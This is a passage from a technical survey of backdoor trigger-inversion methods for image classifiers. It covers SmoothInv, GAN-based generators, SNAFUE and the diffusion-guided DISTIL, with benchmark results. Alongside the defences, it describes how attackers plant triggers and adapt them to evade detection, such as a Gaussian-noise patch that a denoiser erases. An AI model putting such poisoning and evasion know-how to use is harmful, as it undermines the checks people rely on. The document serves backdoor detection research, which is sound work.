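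Part of the reason is that ordinary classifiers classify a huge number of meaningless images with high confidence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. The search can therefore reach the class from almost any starting image by adding a little noise, long before it produces anything recognisable.

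Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds something like noise. Let $f$ be the score for one class, $u$ a small random change to the image, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of $u$ that points off the surface. For small changes, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is roughly $\nabla f \cdot u$, so

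$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

The left side is the classifier's sensitivity to changes off the surface, relative to its sensitivity to all changes. The right side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface. If the classifier mostly ignores off-surface noise, its gradient must run mostly along the surface, and following the gradient changes the image in plausible ways.

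Srinivas and colleagues also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient highlights only the parts of an image that help determine the label, such as a bird and not the branch behind it. In poisoned training data, the trigger also helps determine the label. Sun and Kolter similarly hypothesize that the backdoored classifier has learnt the trigger as one more feature of the target class, so the gradient of a robust version should show the trigger.

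Researchers still use robust gradients to generate images, as in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026). The paper cites a 2021 finding that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same, which is a reason to doubt that they show what the classifier responds to. But robustness doesn't guarantee a readable picture. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks, and even the most robust ones accepted vastly more images than a person would.

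### Averaging over noisy copies

Adversarial training is a poor choice for a suspect classifier. It needs training data, and it changes the weights, which might remove the backdoor before anyone has seen it. Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone. If $F(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, the smoothed classifier is

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(T(x+n_i)\big), \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

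where each $n_i$ is a fresh grid of random noise and $\sigma$ is its strength, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The operation $T$ is either a denoiser or nothing at all. With enough copies, one can prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of $x$. SmoothInv uses 40 copies, which is too few for a useful proof but enough for a gradient.

The gradient of the smoothed classifier is the average of the gradients over noisy copies of the image. A fine adversarial pattern that works on one copy often fails on another, so gradient contributions towards such patterns tend to cancel out, while those towards real features should recur across copies.

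In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) showed that smoothing produces readable gradients without adversarial training. With strong noise ($\sigma = 1$), their search tended to produce one coherent object, and with weak noise ($\sigma = 0.25$) it scattered features around the picture. But they had trained their network on noisy images. A classifier not trained on such noise usually misclassifies noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of it.

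The forerunner of SmoothInv used a conventional denoising network. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, perturbed images to move the classifier's predictions away from the correct labels, then looked for suspicious patches in the results. With the denoiser, they found patches in the trigger's colours, except when the trigger was random noise. Smoothing without the denoiser produced no obvious pattern. They also asked 15 people to judge whether classifiers were poisoned. The five who worked with denoised smoothing were right 89% of the time, against 68% for the five who saw perturbed images from the unsmoothed classifier. No group tried smoothing without a denoiser, so these accuracy figures don't separate the effect of smoothing from that of denoising.

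SmoothInv's denoiser is a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and it takes only one denoising step for each noisy copy. The search changes the pixels of $x$ directly, and the denoiser only filters the noisy copies before they reach the classifier, whereas most methods with a generative prior use the prior to generate the trigger. The recovered trigger can therefore contain anything, but the search gains nothing from pixels that the denoiser removes.

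Sun and Kolter then asked whether they needed the denoiser. To find a trigger, they only need the smoothed classifier to respond to it, even if the classifier can't recognise noisy images. Smoothing one of their ImageNet classifiers, Blind-P, at $\sigma = 0.25$ without a denoiser reduced its accuracy on clean images from 69.3% to 2.8%, but the planted trigger still had an ASR of 94.9%. With the denoiser, the accuracy was 63.1% and the trigger's ASR was 87.7%.

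### The search and the test for the target class

SmoothInv has no mask or pattern to optimise. It starts from one clean image $x$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\lVert \delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\; -\log G_t(x+\delta),$$

where $G_t$ is the smoothed probability of class $t$. The L2 norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the limit $\epsilon$ confines the search to a ball around the image. Each of the 400 steps moves $\delta$ a fixed distance, $\epsilon/20$, in the direction that lowers the loss. If $\delta$ leaves the ball, the method shrinks it back to the edge. This is projected gradient descent.

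An L2 limit allows both patches and faint noise. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers. With $\epsilon = 10$, the search could change about 33 pixels from black to white, or shift every number by about 0.026, which would be hard to see. The smoothing has to steer the search towards large changes in a few pixels.

Neural Cleanse finds the target class by comparing mask sizes, but SmoothInv gives every class the same $\epsilon$, so Sun and Kolter instead add the perturbation found on one image to other clean images. The perturbation should work on most of them if $t$ is the backdoor's target, but barely transfer if $t$ is a normal class. This test identified the right class in all four classifiers they studied. It needs several clean images, although the search itself needs only one.

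### Results on four classifiers

The four classifiers had different triggers. One was a TrojAI model with 38 classes, whose trigger was a green polygon of 1,126 pixels on the foreground object and worked only on certain source classes. HTBA, named after the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, was a two-class ImageNet model whose trigger was a 30 × 30 square of random colours placed anywhere in the image. Blind-P and Blind-S were 1,000-class ImageNet models with triggers in the top left corner. The trigger was a nine-pixel pattern for Blind-P and a single pixel for Blind-S.

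Sun and Kolter took ten random starting images for each classifier and assumed they knew the target class. For each image, they tried four noise levels and two values of $\epsilon$, 5 and 10, and kept the perturbation with the highest ASR on the original, unsmoothed classifier. They also gave a single image to each of the other methods, including PixelInv, which changes individual pixels without a mask. The plain adversarial search is SmoothInv without the smoothing.

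| Average ASR (%) | TrojAI | HTBA | Blind-P | Blind-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100.0 | 54.0 | 99.3 | 79.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TopoTrigger | 28.4 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| PixelInv | 10.8 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 43.2 |
| Plain adversarial search | 36.0 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| SmoothInv with diffusion | 72.0 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| SmoothInv without diffusion | 88.0 | 88.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

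The version without diffusion did better on every classifier, by 5 to 16 percentage points. The gap was widest for the TrojAI model, but that result is also the least certain because the model came with only five clean images. Both versions did far better than the older inversion methods, though the comparison is a little unfair to Neural Cleanse, which normally searches over a set of images.

The plain adversarial search is the more informative baseline. It scored about 84% on the two Blind models, so smoothing without diffusion added only about 15 points there, compared with 52 on TrojAI. The selection also favored SmoothInv, because the plain search has no noise level to vary and so had fewer settings to choose from.

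Sun and Kolter say the scores are lower with diffusion because the denoiser weakens the planted trigger. The results for the Blind models fit this explanation well. The next table gives the planted trigger's ASR in the smoothed classifier at each noise level.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Blind-P, no denoiser | Blind-P, denoiser | Blind-S, no denoiser | Blind-S, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 59.2 |
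| 0.25 | 94.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 21.5 |
| 0.50 | 40.1 | 1.7 | 81.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the denoiser removed nearly every trace of both triggers, although the classifiers still recognised more than half of the clean images. Because Sun and Kolter kept the best setting for each image, the ASRs in the main comparison hardly reflect these failures.

The explanation works less well for the other two classifiers. In the TrojAI model, the planted trigger survived smoothing at least as well with the denoiser as without it, but the recovered trigger was still worse. This check used only the five clean images. For HTBA, the planted trigger had an ASR of 100% without the denoiser at $\sigma = 0.25$, but accuracy on clean images was 0%, which in a two-class model means every test image got the other label. If these were images of the source class, the noise alone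 made the model assign them to the target class, so the 100% ASR isn't evidence that the trigger worked. A similar effect may explain why Blind-S reached 97% at the highest noise level, up from 79.7% without smoothing.

### Appearance and likeness

The two versions rank differently when judged by how their triggers look rather than by ASR. On the TrojAI model, the version without diffusion tended to put marks in the background, while the one with diffusion more often put them on the foreground object, where the attacker had placed the polygon. On HTBA, the diffusion version produced more distinct patches, while the other left vague artefacts. Sun and Kolter saw no difference on Blind-P and Blind-S. They conclude that a denoiser may give better visualisations even if the triggers are less effective.

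They judged these results by eye, and they had planted the triggers or already knew them. They describe the recovered triggers as very similar to the planted ones, which is fair in some respects. The TrojAI pictures contain a concentrated green region, and the HTBA pictures contain small red, green and blue spots, all of which are colours in the planted square. On the Blind models, high-contrast pixels appear in the correct corner.

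For two of the classifiers, the search could not have returned the planted trigger. Adding the polygon changes a TrojAI image by an average L2 distance of 47.5, and adding the square changes an HTBA image by 25.1, but the search was limited to a distance of 10. For Blind-S the distance is only 1.0, so the search could also make changes that the attacker never made. For HTBA and Blind-S, the search found triggers with higher ASRs than the planted ones. The recovered triggers probably combine part of the planted trigger with other features that favour the target class.

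The denoiser also slows the search. On a ResNet-18, a plain search took 9 seconds per image. With the diffusion model, it took more than five minutes using ten noisy copies and about 17 minutes on four GPUs using 40 copies.

### A trigger that the denoiser erases

Sun and Kolter also looked for a trigger that would defeat their method. They backdoored an ImageNet classifier with a 10 × 10 patch of Gaussian noise, the same kind of noise that smoothing adds. The patch had an ASR of 100% in the original classifier, but zero in the smoothed classifier with the diffusion denoiser, even at the lowest noise level, 0.12. The denoiser is trained to remove Gaussian noise and can't distinguish the attacker's noise from the defender's, so it removes the patch too. The classifier then can't respond to the patch, and the gradient doesn't guide the search toward it.

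Without the denoiser, the patch still worked in the smoothed classifier, although accuracy on clean images fell sharply. The search then recovered triggers with an average ASR of 64.8% for $\epsilon = 10$ and 91.2% for $\epsilon = 20$, and a dense, colourful pattern appeared in the top left of the pictures. This is strong evidence that a generative prior can prevent the search from finding a trigger that it would otherwise find. However, the evidence comes from only one trigger, which Sun and Kolter designed to exploit this weakness.

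Other researchers use the same property as a defence. *SemPurify* (2026) describes several methods that pass incoming images through a diffusion model to destroy any trigger before classification. SampDetox, for example, finds the most visible triggers and adds stronger noise there before denoising. This property can also make a diffusion model unsuitable for reverse-engineering a trigger, because the model may remove the trigger it is meant to recover.

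An attacker can also target the smoothing. Sun and Kolter retrained Blind-P to classify triggered images correctly when noise was added. This reduced the planted trigger's ASR in the smoothed classifier from 94.9% to 59.6%, but the search without diffusion still found perturbations with an average ASR of 88.8%. The retraining also weakened the backdoor slightly, from 99.3% to 92.6%.

### Other triggers and later tests

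SmoothInv works only for patches. Sun and Kolter say it does not apply to warping, colour filters or adaptive imperceptible perturbations, and they suspect the L2 ball is the reason. A filter that changes every pixel noticeably would be far outside the ball. They suggest replacing the added perturbation with a small network that transforms the image, but did not test this.

The number of classifiers is small too. Besides the four in the main comparison and the variants made to resist the method, Sun and Kolter tested a backdoored CLIP model, where the version without diffusion reached 93.5% for $\epsilon = 10$. They chose the TrojAI model at random, but one model is little evidence about the rest of that benchmark. Reese and colleagues list AUCs of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 for three teams' inversion methods in TrojAI's February 2021 image-classification round, and four classifiers are too few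 to compare SmoothInv with those methods.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) later tested the version without diffusion on another kind of backdoor, with less favourable results. Non-target classes also had high ASRs, so the method did not reliably identify the target class.

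## Searching through a GAN or another generator network

Another family of methods, unlike SmoothInv, uses a generator network to produce the trigger. The search adjusts numbers inside the generator instead of changing pixels directly.

Suppose the generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\nabla_z L\big(f(G(z)), t\big) = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x L\big(f(x), t\big).$$

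The last factor is the pixel gradient that earlier methods follow. The Jacobian $J_G(z)$ lists how much each pixel changes when each entry of $z$ changes, and multiplying by it converts the pixel gradient into a direction for $z$. This removes any part of the pixel gradient that no small change in $z$ could produce. A latent vector usually has a few hundred numbers at most, far fewer than the image, so the multiplication removes most of the directions that carry adversarial noise.

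Instead of adjusting $z$, the search can change the activations of an intermediate layer of the generator, which gives access to images that no latent vector produces, or it can change the generator's weights. This extra freedom weakens the prior, whose strength also depends on what the generator has learnt. Some generators used in trigger inversion encode no information about natural images.

### Generators trained from scratch

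Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, set out to detect backdoors without any clean data. They first search for images that the classifier assigns to each class with high confidence, and use these in place of training images. They then train a generator $G(z,t)$, which takes a random vector and a class and outputs a perturbation to add to an image. The suspect classifier, with its weights frozen, takes the place of the GAN's discriminator. The loss is

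$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_t(x+G(z,t))\big] + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - s)\big],$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of class $t$ and $s$ is a size limit that the defender chooses. The first term rewards perturbations that send images to $t$, and the third penalises large ones. The middle term should make the altered images hard to distinguish from the originals. But the suspect classifier has never learnt to distinguish real images from generated ones, so this term probably adds little realism.

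One generator covers all the classes, so DeepInspect doesn't need a separate search for each. It then flags any class whose perturbations are unusually small, much as Neural Cleanse does with masks. This test separated the backdoored and clean versions of all five models in the experiments. Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because the defender needs only the classifier's confidence scores. However, the searches they describe use gradient descent through the classifier, which normally requires its weights. For large images, training a full-size generator took too much computation and was too unstable, so for three of the models the generator produced a compressed code that a second network expanded. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the same group still gave running time on large models as DeepInspect's drawback.

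Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, trained a generator for a different reason: a single recovered trigger is only one of a continuous range of patterns that work. They backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with 3 × 3 pixel patterns and ran a pixel search several times from different random starts. The recovered triggers varied widely, and many had a higher ASR than the planted one. Qiao and colleagues concluded that the classifier generalises from the planted trigger to the whole range.

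A GAN normally learns from examples, and a defender has no examples of triggers. Their method, MESA, therefore trains a small generator to produce patterns that work and are as varied as possible. Its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \beta - f_t(A(x, G(z)))\big) - \alpha \hat{H},$$

where $A$ pastes the pattern at a random place in the image $x$, and $\hat{H}$ is a second network's estimate of the patterns' entropy, or how spread out they are. The first term is zero once the classifier gives $t$ a probability of at least $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0$, the generator produced only a few patterns, and with $\alpha = 10$ many of its patterns failed. Qiao and colleagues settled on 0.1.

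For a checkerboard trigger, the generator produced the checkerboard, the same pattern with black and white swapped, and patterns in between. The classifier also responds to the swapped version, but a pixel search that returned only that version would have scored badly on similarity to the planted trigger. The variety also helped to remove backdoors. For 51 black-and-white trigger patterns, Qiao and colleagues retrained classifiers on correctly labeled images containing generated triggers. In the worst case, the planted trigger had an ASR of 5.9% after retraining, compared with over 51% after retraining with a single recovered trigger.

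The defender has to know the trigger's size, and the generator is tiny, with 27 outputs for the colour values of nine pixels. Like DeepInspect's generator, it learns what one classifier responds to, without learning what photographs look like. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), the 2020 method GangSweep also uses a GAN to make perturbation masks, and examines how far and how consistently they move images in the classifier's feature space. Qiao and colleagues argue that unnatural triggers are no problem for their defence, and that attackers usually choose triggers unlike the training images to get a high attack success rate. If they are right, such triggers are a serious problem for a generator trained on photographs.

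### Robust feature-level adversaries

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, a GAN trained on the natural images in ImageNet to generate pictures of that dataset's 1,000 classes. They were looking for weaknesses in ordinary classifiers rather than for backdoors, and wanted adversarial patches that people could describe.

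The search starts from an ordinary BigGAN image. It adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations of one of the generator's internal layers, along with slight changes to its input, and the remaining layers turn the result into a square patch $P_\delta$. The method then distorts the patch at random, by changing its colours, blurring it, adding noise, rotating it or changing the perspective. It pastes the patch at a random position in a random photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the area. The gradient runs back from the classifier through the pasting, the distortion and the later layers of BigGAN to $\delta$. Over many rounds, the search solves

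$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,\ell}\Big[L\big(f(A(x, \tau(P_\delta), \ell)),\, t\big)\Big] + R(P_\delta),$$

where $\tau$ is the distortion, $\ell$ the position and $R$ a set of penalties. The averaging favours features that work regardless of the photograph, position and distortion. If all the photographs come from one source class, the search can also find features that work only in combination with that class, which is useful for backdoors limited to a source class.

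The penalties are

$$R(P) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(P) + \lambda_2 L_D(P) + \lambda_3 H\big(c(P)\big) - \lambda_4 L\big(c(P), t\big).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$ adds up differences between neighbouring pixels, and $L_D$ is high when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as fake. The last two terms use an auxiliary classifier $c$. The entropy $H$ is high when $c$ spreads its probabilities over many classes, so penalising it favours a patch that looks like one specific thing. The last term is subtracted, so the total falls as $c$ assigns $t$ a lower probability. Casper and colleagues chose adversarially trained networks for $c$ because they made the patches easier to interpret.

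As in feature visualisation, the target class's natural features can hide the trigger. The last term is a penalty that addresses this by pushing the search towards another way to reach the class, such as a fork for "cicada". The classifier under attack can also serve as $c$. This would probably be a mistake if that classifier is backdoored, because it may assign a picture of the trigger alone to $t$, and the penalty would then push the trigger out of the patch.

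Casper and colleagues tested the parts of the method by making 250 patches with each of seven versions of it. The version that optimised pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise penalties, was the least effective at changing the classifier's answer. A pixel search can in principle produce any image that BigGAN can, so the generator evidently made effective patches easier to find. Pasting in photographs of the target class gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024, so the patches did more than show a small picture of the class.

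The disguise was not always complete. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, and the classifier labelled it a crane when it filled the whole image. But its colours and pattern resembled a pufferfish, and Casper and colleagues suggest that these may have become more prominent when the patch was small. An inspector who reported a crane would have described the picture correctly but misunderstood how the classifier responded to the patch.

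### Finetuning the generator

Each run of that search produces one patch. For their trojan benchmark, Casper and colleagues added a version called RFLA-Gen (RFLA stands for robust feature-level adversaries), which finetunes the generator's weights instead of perturbing its activations. Different random inputs to the finetuned generator give different patches, which the defender can sample and screen quickly. Qiao and colleagues had a similar aim, but this generator can already produce photographic images when finetuning starts.

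The two versions produced different pictures for the same backdoors. In the patches made by perturbing the generator's activations, 98 of 100 people recognised the fork trigger, but only 1 of 100 recognised it in the patches from the finetuned generator. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the pictures must depend heavily on how the search uses the generator.

Yun and colleagues developed the method further as RFLA-Gen2, for the 2024 competition that Casper and colleagues describe. They finetuned BigGAN with an added loss to keep the patches from resembling the target class, and selected the most effective patches from several training runs. They also compared the backdoored classifier with a benign one. A classifier trained to label forks as cicadas may also confuse cicadas with other things that look like forks, which a benign classifier would not do. For natural-object triggers,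 they therefore checked whether the backdoored classifier assigned the generated patch to one of the classes it confused with the target class.

RFLA-Gen2 found all four of the competition's secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The result is impressive, but the test suited the method because all four objects appear in ImageNet photographs, so BigGAN's training data almost certainly included them. Two of the winning guesses, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are names of ImageNet classes. Public ImageNet classifiers also provide a benign model for comparison, which a defender with a custom classifier may not have.

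### What a GAN cannot draw

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits their method. BigGAN is unlikely to generate an exact checkerboard of nine pixels or a square of random colours. Even an object in the training data may be missing from a GAN's output, because GANs are prone to mode dropping, in which the generator stops producing some kinds of training image.

Triggers that transform the whole image are harder to recover because a generator that draws patches cannot produce a warp or a change of style. At best, it could draw a patch with the right texture, such as jaguar fur. In the trojan benchmark, none of the methods, including both versions of this one, generally succeeded on the four style triggers.

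Perturbing the generator's activations or finetuning its weights lets it produce images outside its usual range. This may help with an unusual trigger, but it also allows texture that no photograph would contain, and the classifier may respond to that texture instead of the object that people see. The search also doesn't indicate when the generator can't produce the trigger. It still returns the most effective patch the generator can produce, and some natural-looking patch will often work reasonably well on a classifier, whether backdoored or clean.

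### Replacing synthetic patches with photographs

In their 2021 paper, Casper and colleagues tested by hand whether their patches worked because of the objects people saw in them. The patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a picture of a traffic light onto an image of a bee. The classifier gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" a probability of 97% after it.

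Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for such photographs. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), first makes 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and keeps the ten most effective. It then runs these patches and about 250,000 natural images through the suspect classifier, and uses each image's activations in the layer just before the output as its embedding. SNAFUE gives less weight to features that vary widely among the synthetic patches and more weight to the patches that worked best. It selects the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch, pastes each into 50 photographs of the source class, and keeps the ten that most raise the target class's probability.

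The results are easy to name because they are all pictures of real things. For example, SNAFUE found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope tends to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "carton". The final test also measures the effect of the natural images themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the synthetic patches worked through hidden textures. It can still be unclear which part of an image matters. For one pair of dog breeds, the ten images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell by looking which of these had changed the classifier's answer.

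SNAFUE can't find anything that is missing from its collection of images, and the images it selects are often less effective than the synthetic patches. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source images, but only one of the 1,000 natural images that SNAFUE selected did. The classifier was evidently responding to something in the synthetic patches that the natural images lacked. SNAFUE did better between similar classes, where 6.9% of the selected images worked at least half the time, but so did 10.4% of pieces cut from pictures of the target class, with the same amount of screening.

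A planted natural-object trigger should be easier to find, because the attacker has trained the classifier to respond to real examples of it. But SNAFUE's filtering may make it harder. To avoid returning pictures of the target class, SNAFUE discards any image for which the suspect classifier ranks that class among its top ten. It would therefore discard a photograph of a fork that sets off the "cicada" backdoor. Enough useful images evidently passed this filter in the trojan benchmark, since people recognised the apple and the sandwich nearly every time. They rarely recognised the green star or the strawberry, although the 2022 collection included four trojan triggers, presumably the benchmark's four patches.

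In the 2024 competition, an entry that used SNAFUE found only one of the four secret triggers, the spoon. For the class "drum", its answer was a barrel, but the trigger was a carrot. For "punching bag", its answer was boxing gloves, but the trigger was a potted plant. A clean classifier might well associate both wrong answers with those classes.

### Generating examples of a semantic backdoor

A semantic backdoor adds a whole category of images to a class, so there is no patch to draw. Berta and colleagues instead generate complete images that the classifier assigns to a class but that differ from its usual members. They start with a clean training image of class $y$ and take its internal features $h$ from the layer before the output. They then look for other features, $h^*$, that point in a different direction but still lead to $y$:

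$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat h}\big[\gamma \cos(h, \hat h) - p_y(\hat h)\big],$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $y$, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. At this stage there is no image. In the second step, a convolutional network $g$ with weights $\theta$ draws one whose features match $h^*$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\big[\gamma \cos\big(h(g_\theta), h^*\big) + p_y(g_\theta)\big].$$

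Berta and colleagues call $g$ a prior network, but it isn't pretrained. They follow *Deep Image Prior*, a 2018 method that fits an untrained network to one image at a time. Any prior it provides comes from its architecture, because convolutional layers tend to produce coherent shapes more readily than noise. Without pretraining, the network isn't biased towards particular objects, such as horses or fruit.

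This approach uses the generated images to compare classifiers rather than to show them to people. It assumes that a consumer protection authority knows the training data and method, and trains its own clean and poisoned models for reference. If a suspect model's outputs on the generated images are far from those of the clean models, the authority judges it to be poisoned. Ordinary test images worked at least as well as generated ones when backdoors were easy to detect, but generated images worked better when the attacker had trained the poisoned model to imitate a clean one. In a mixed test that included such hidden backdoors, generated images scored 0.72 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for test images and 0 for K-Arm. On a face dataset, generated images scored only 0.07.

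Berta and colleagues ran an ablation on the hidden backdoors to test what the prior network contributed. One variant optimised the pixels directly, and others merged the two steps or left out the move away from clean images. The full method did better than all of them at almost every strength of the attacker's imitation. The prior network therefore helped with detection, but the ablation did not measure whether it made the images more readable or more similar to the attacker's.

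One example suggests the images can be readable. After an attacker added fruit and vegetables to the "horse" class of a CIFAR-10 model, the method generated fruit-like images for that class. The untrained network can't have supplied the fruit, so the fruit probably came from the classifier. But the classifier was adversarially trained, and such classifiers tend to have readable gradients anyway, so the untrained network may only partly explain why the images were readable.

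## Steering a diffusion model with the suspect classifier

A search through a GAN changes the generator's starting numbers, and the generator then draws the picture in one pass. A diffusion model draws a picture in many denoising steps, so the suspect classifier can influence each step. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) built a trigger-inversion method on this idea. They wanted to avoid adversarial noise, particularly in cases where an attacker uses adversarial training while planting a backdoor. The backdoored classifier may then resist noise better than a clean one, so a pixel search could make the clean classifier look more suspicious.

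### A guided denoising run

For each pair of a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, DISTIL starts from pure Gaussian noise and denoises it in 50 steps. Let $x_k$ be the image with $k$ steps left. Without guidance, the diffusion model estimates a slightly cleaner image $\mu(x_k)$ and draws $x_{k-1}$ at random from a normal distribution around it, with covariance $\Sigma_k$. DISTIL moves the centre of that distribution to

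$$\tilde\mu(x_k) = \mu(x_k) + \Sigma_k \nabla_{x_k}\log\frac{f_t(x_k)}{f_s(x_k)} + \lambda_1\eta_k,$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the suspect classifier's probabilities for the two classes.

The gradient gives the change in each pixel that would raise the classifier's probability for $t$ relative to $s$. A classifier's probabilities share one denominator, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the raw scores for $t$ and $s$, and the scores for other classes don't affect it. A run can therefore end with a picture that the classifier assigns to a third class.

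The factor $\Sigma_k$ comes from a short calculation. The log density of the unguided step is $-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu)$ plus a constant. For small changes the log ratio is roughly linear, $g^\top x$ plus a constant, where $g$ is its gradient. Adding the two and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance, centred on $\mu+\Sigma_k g$. Leaving the noise term aside, the whole run therefore favours images with a high value of

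$$\log p(x) + \log f_t(x) - \log f_s(x).$$

The formula has no separate weight to scale the classifier's influence. $\Sigma_k$ is usually large at the start and small at the end, so the classifier affects the broad layout more than the fine detail. This probably helps keep adversarial noise out.

The last term, $\eta_k$, is a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\lambda_1$ sets its strength. In the appendix, Mirzaei and colleagues also multiply it by $k$, so the noise fades as the image forms. The next gradient comes from this noisy image, which makes it harder for the run to build a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. SmoothInv uses noise for a similar reason, but it averages over 40 noisy copies, while DISTIL draws new noise once per step.

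When the run ends, DISTIL accepts the picture $x_0$ as a recovered trigger if the classifier's probability for class $t$ is at least a set threshold, such as 0.95. Otherwise it starts again from new noise, up to five times.

The suspect classifier has to classify unfinished images, which are mostly noise in the early steps and which it was not trained on. When Sun and Kolter added noise to the inputs of a backdoored ImageNet classifier, its accuracy collapsed but the planted trigger still worked. The early gradients could therefore still contain information about the trigger, even when they contain little about ordinary objects.

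A bigger difficulty is that the target class's natural features can hide the trigger, as in feature visualisation. A picture of a cicada would pass the 0.95 test for "cicada" even in a clean classifier, and DISTIL has no penalty against this like the one Casper and colleagues used. To find evidence of a backdoor, the defender has to add the picture to other images and see how the classifier's predictions change.

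### From a picture to a verdict

To measure a recovered trigger $\delta$, DISTIL adds it to held-out images of the source class and calculates its strength:

$$S(s,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_t(x+\delta) - f_s(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the altered images get an average probability of 0.90 for the target class and 0.05 for the source class, the strength is 0.85. If the addition has no effect on the classifier, the strength is close to −1. The classifier's score is the highest strength over all pairs. DISTIL reports a backdoor if this score exceeds a threshold, and takes the predicted target class from the pair with the highest strength. Mirzaei and colleagues expect backdoored classifiers to score higher because training has made them rely on one shortcut that works on many images. Clean classifiers also learn shortcuts, but should respond to them less strongly.

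The title calls the method "data-free", but scoring requires images from the source class, and only the drawing can be done without data. An optional version also uses clean images while drawing, combining the unfinished trigger with images of the source class before passing them to the classifier. This should help with backdoors limited to one source class, where the trigger may do nothing on its own. With this version, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points in each of the six TrojAI rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues tested.

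Trying every pair of source and target classes is slow because some models in TrojAI's round 11 have about 130 classes, which makes nearly 17,000 pairs. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, so the number of pairs falls to the number of classes. The source is the class whose average internal features have the lowest cosine similarity to the target's. The theory is that a picture able to move images between such different classes must exploit an unusually strong shortcut. In round 11, this version cut the average time per model from 14.4 hours to 0.2 hours on one GPU.

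The shortcut lowers accuracy by 2.3 to 5.6 points in Mirzaei and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. In round 4, each planted trigger works on a single source class, and the most dissimilar class will seldom be the one the attacker chose. The fast version still judged 82.3% of the models correctly. It probably flagged many of the backdoored models using a picture that affects a class the attacker never targeted. That is good enough for detection, but it is a reason to doubt that the picture shows the planted trigger.

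### Detection results

The largest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of models backdoored in different ways. Mirzaei and colleagues tested 11 attacks on each of three datasets, and added 100 clean models because the collection had only one clean model per network architecture. DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy, and the next best method, BTI-DBF, averaged about 81%. BTI-DBF did slightly better than DISTIL on warped images in two of the three datasets (86.8% against 84.4% on CIFAR-10).

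The TrojAI models became harder with each round, which makes it easier to see where the diffusion model helps. DISTIL averaged 81.4% over the six rounds below.

| Round | Triggers and models | K-Arm | SmoothInv | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trial round with five classes | 91.3 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| 1 | Polygons that work on every class | 90.0 | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| 2 | Colour filters too; some triggers limited to certain source classes | 76.4 | 67.5 | 79.5 |
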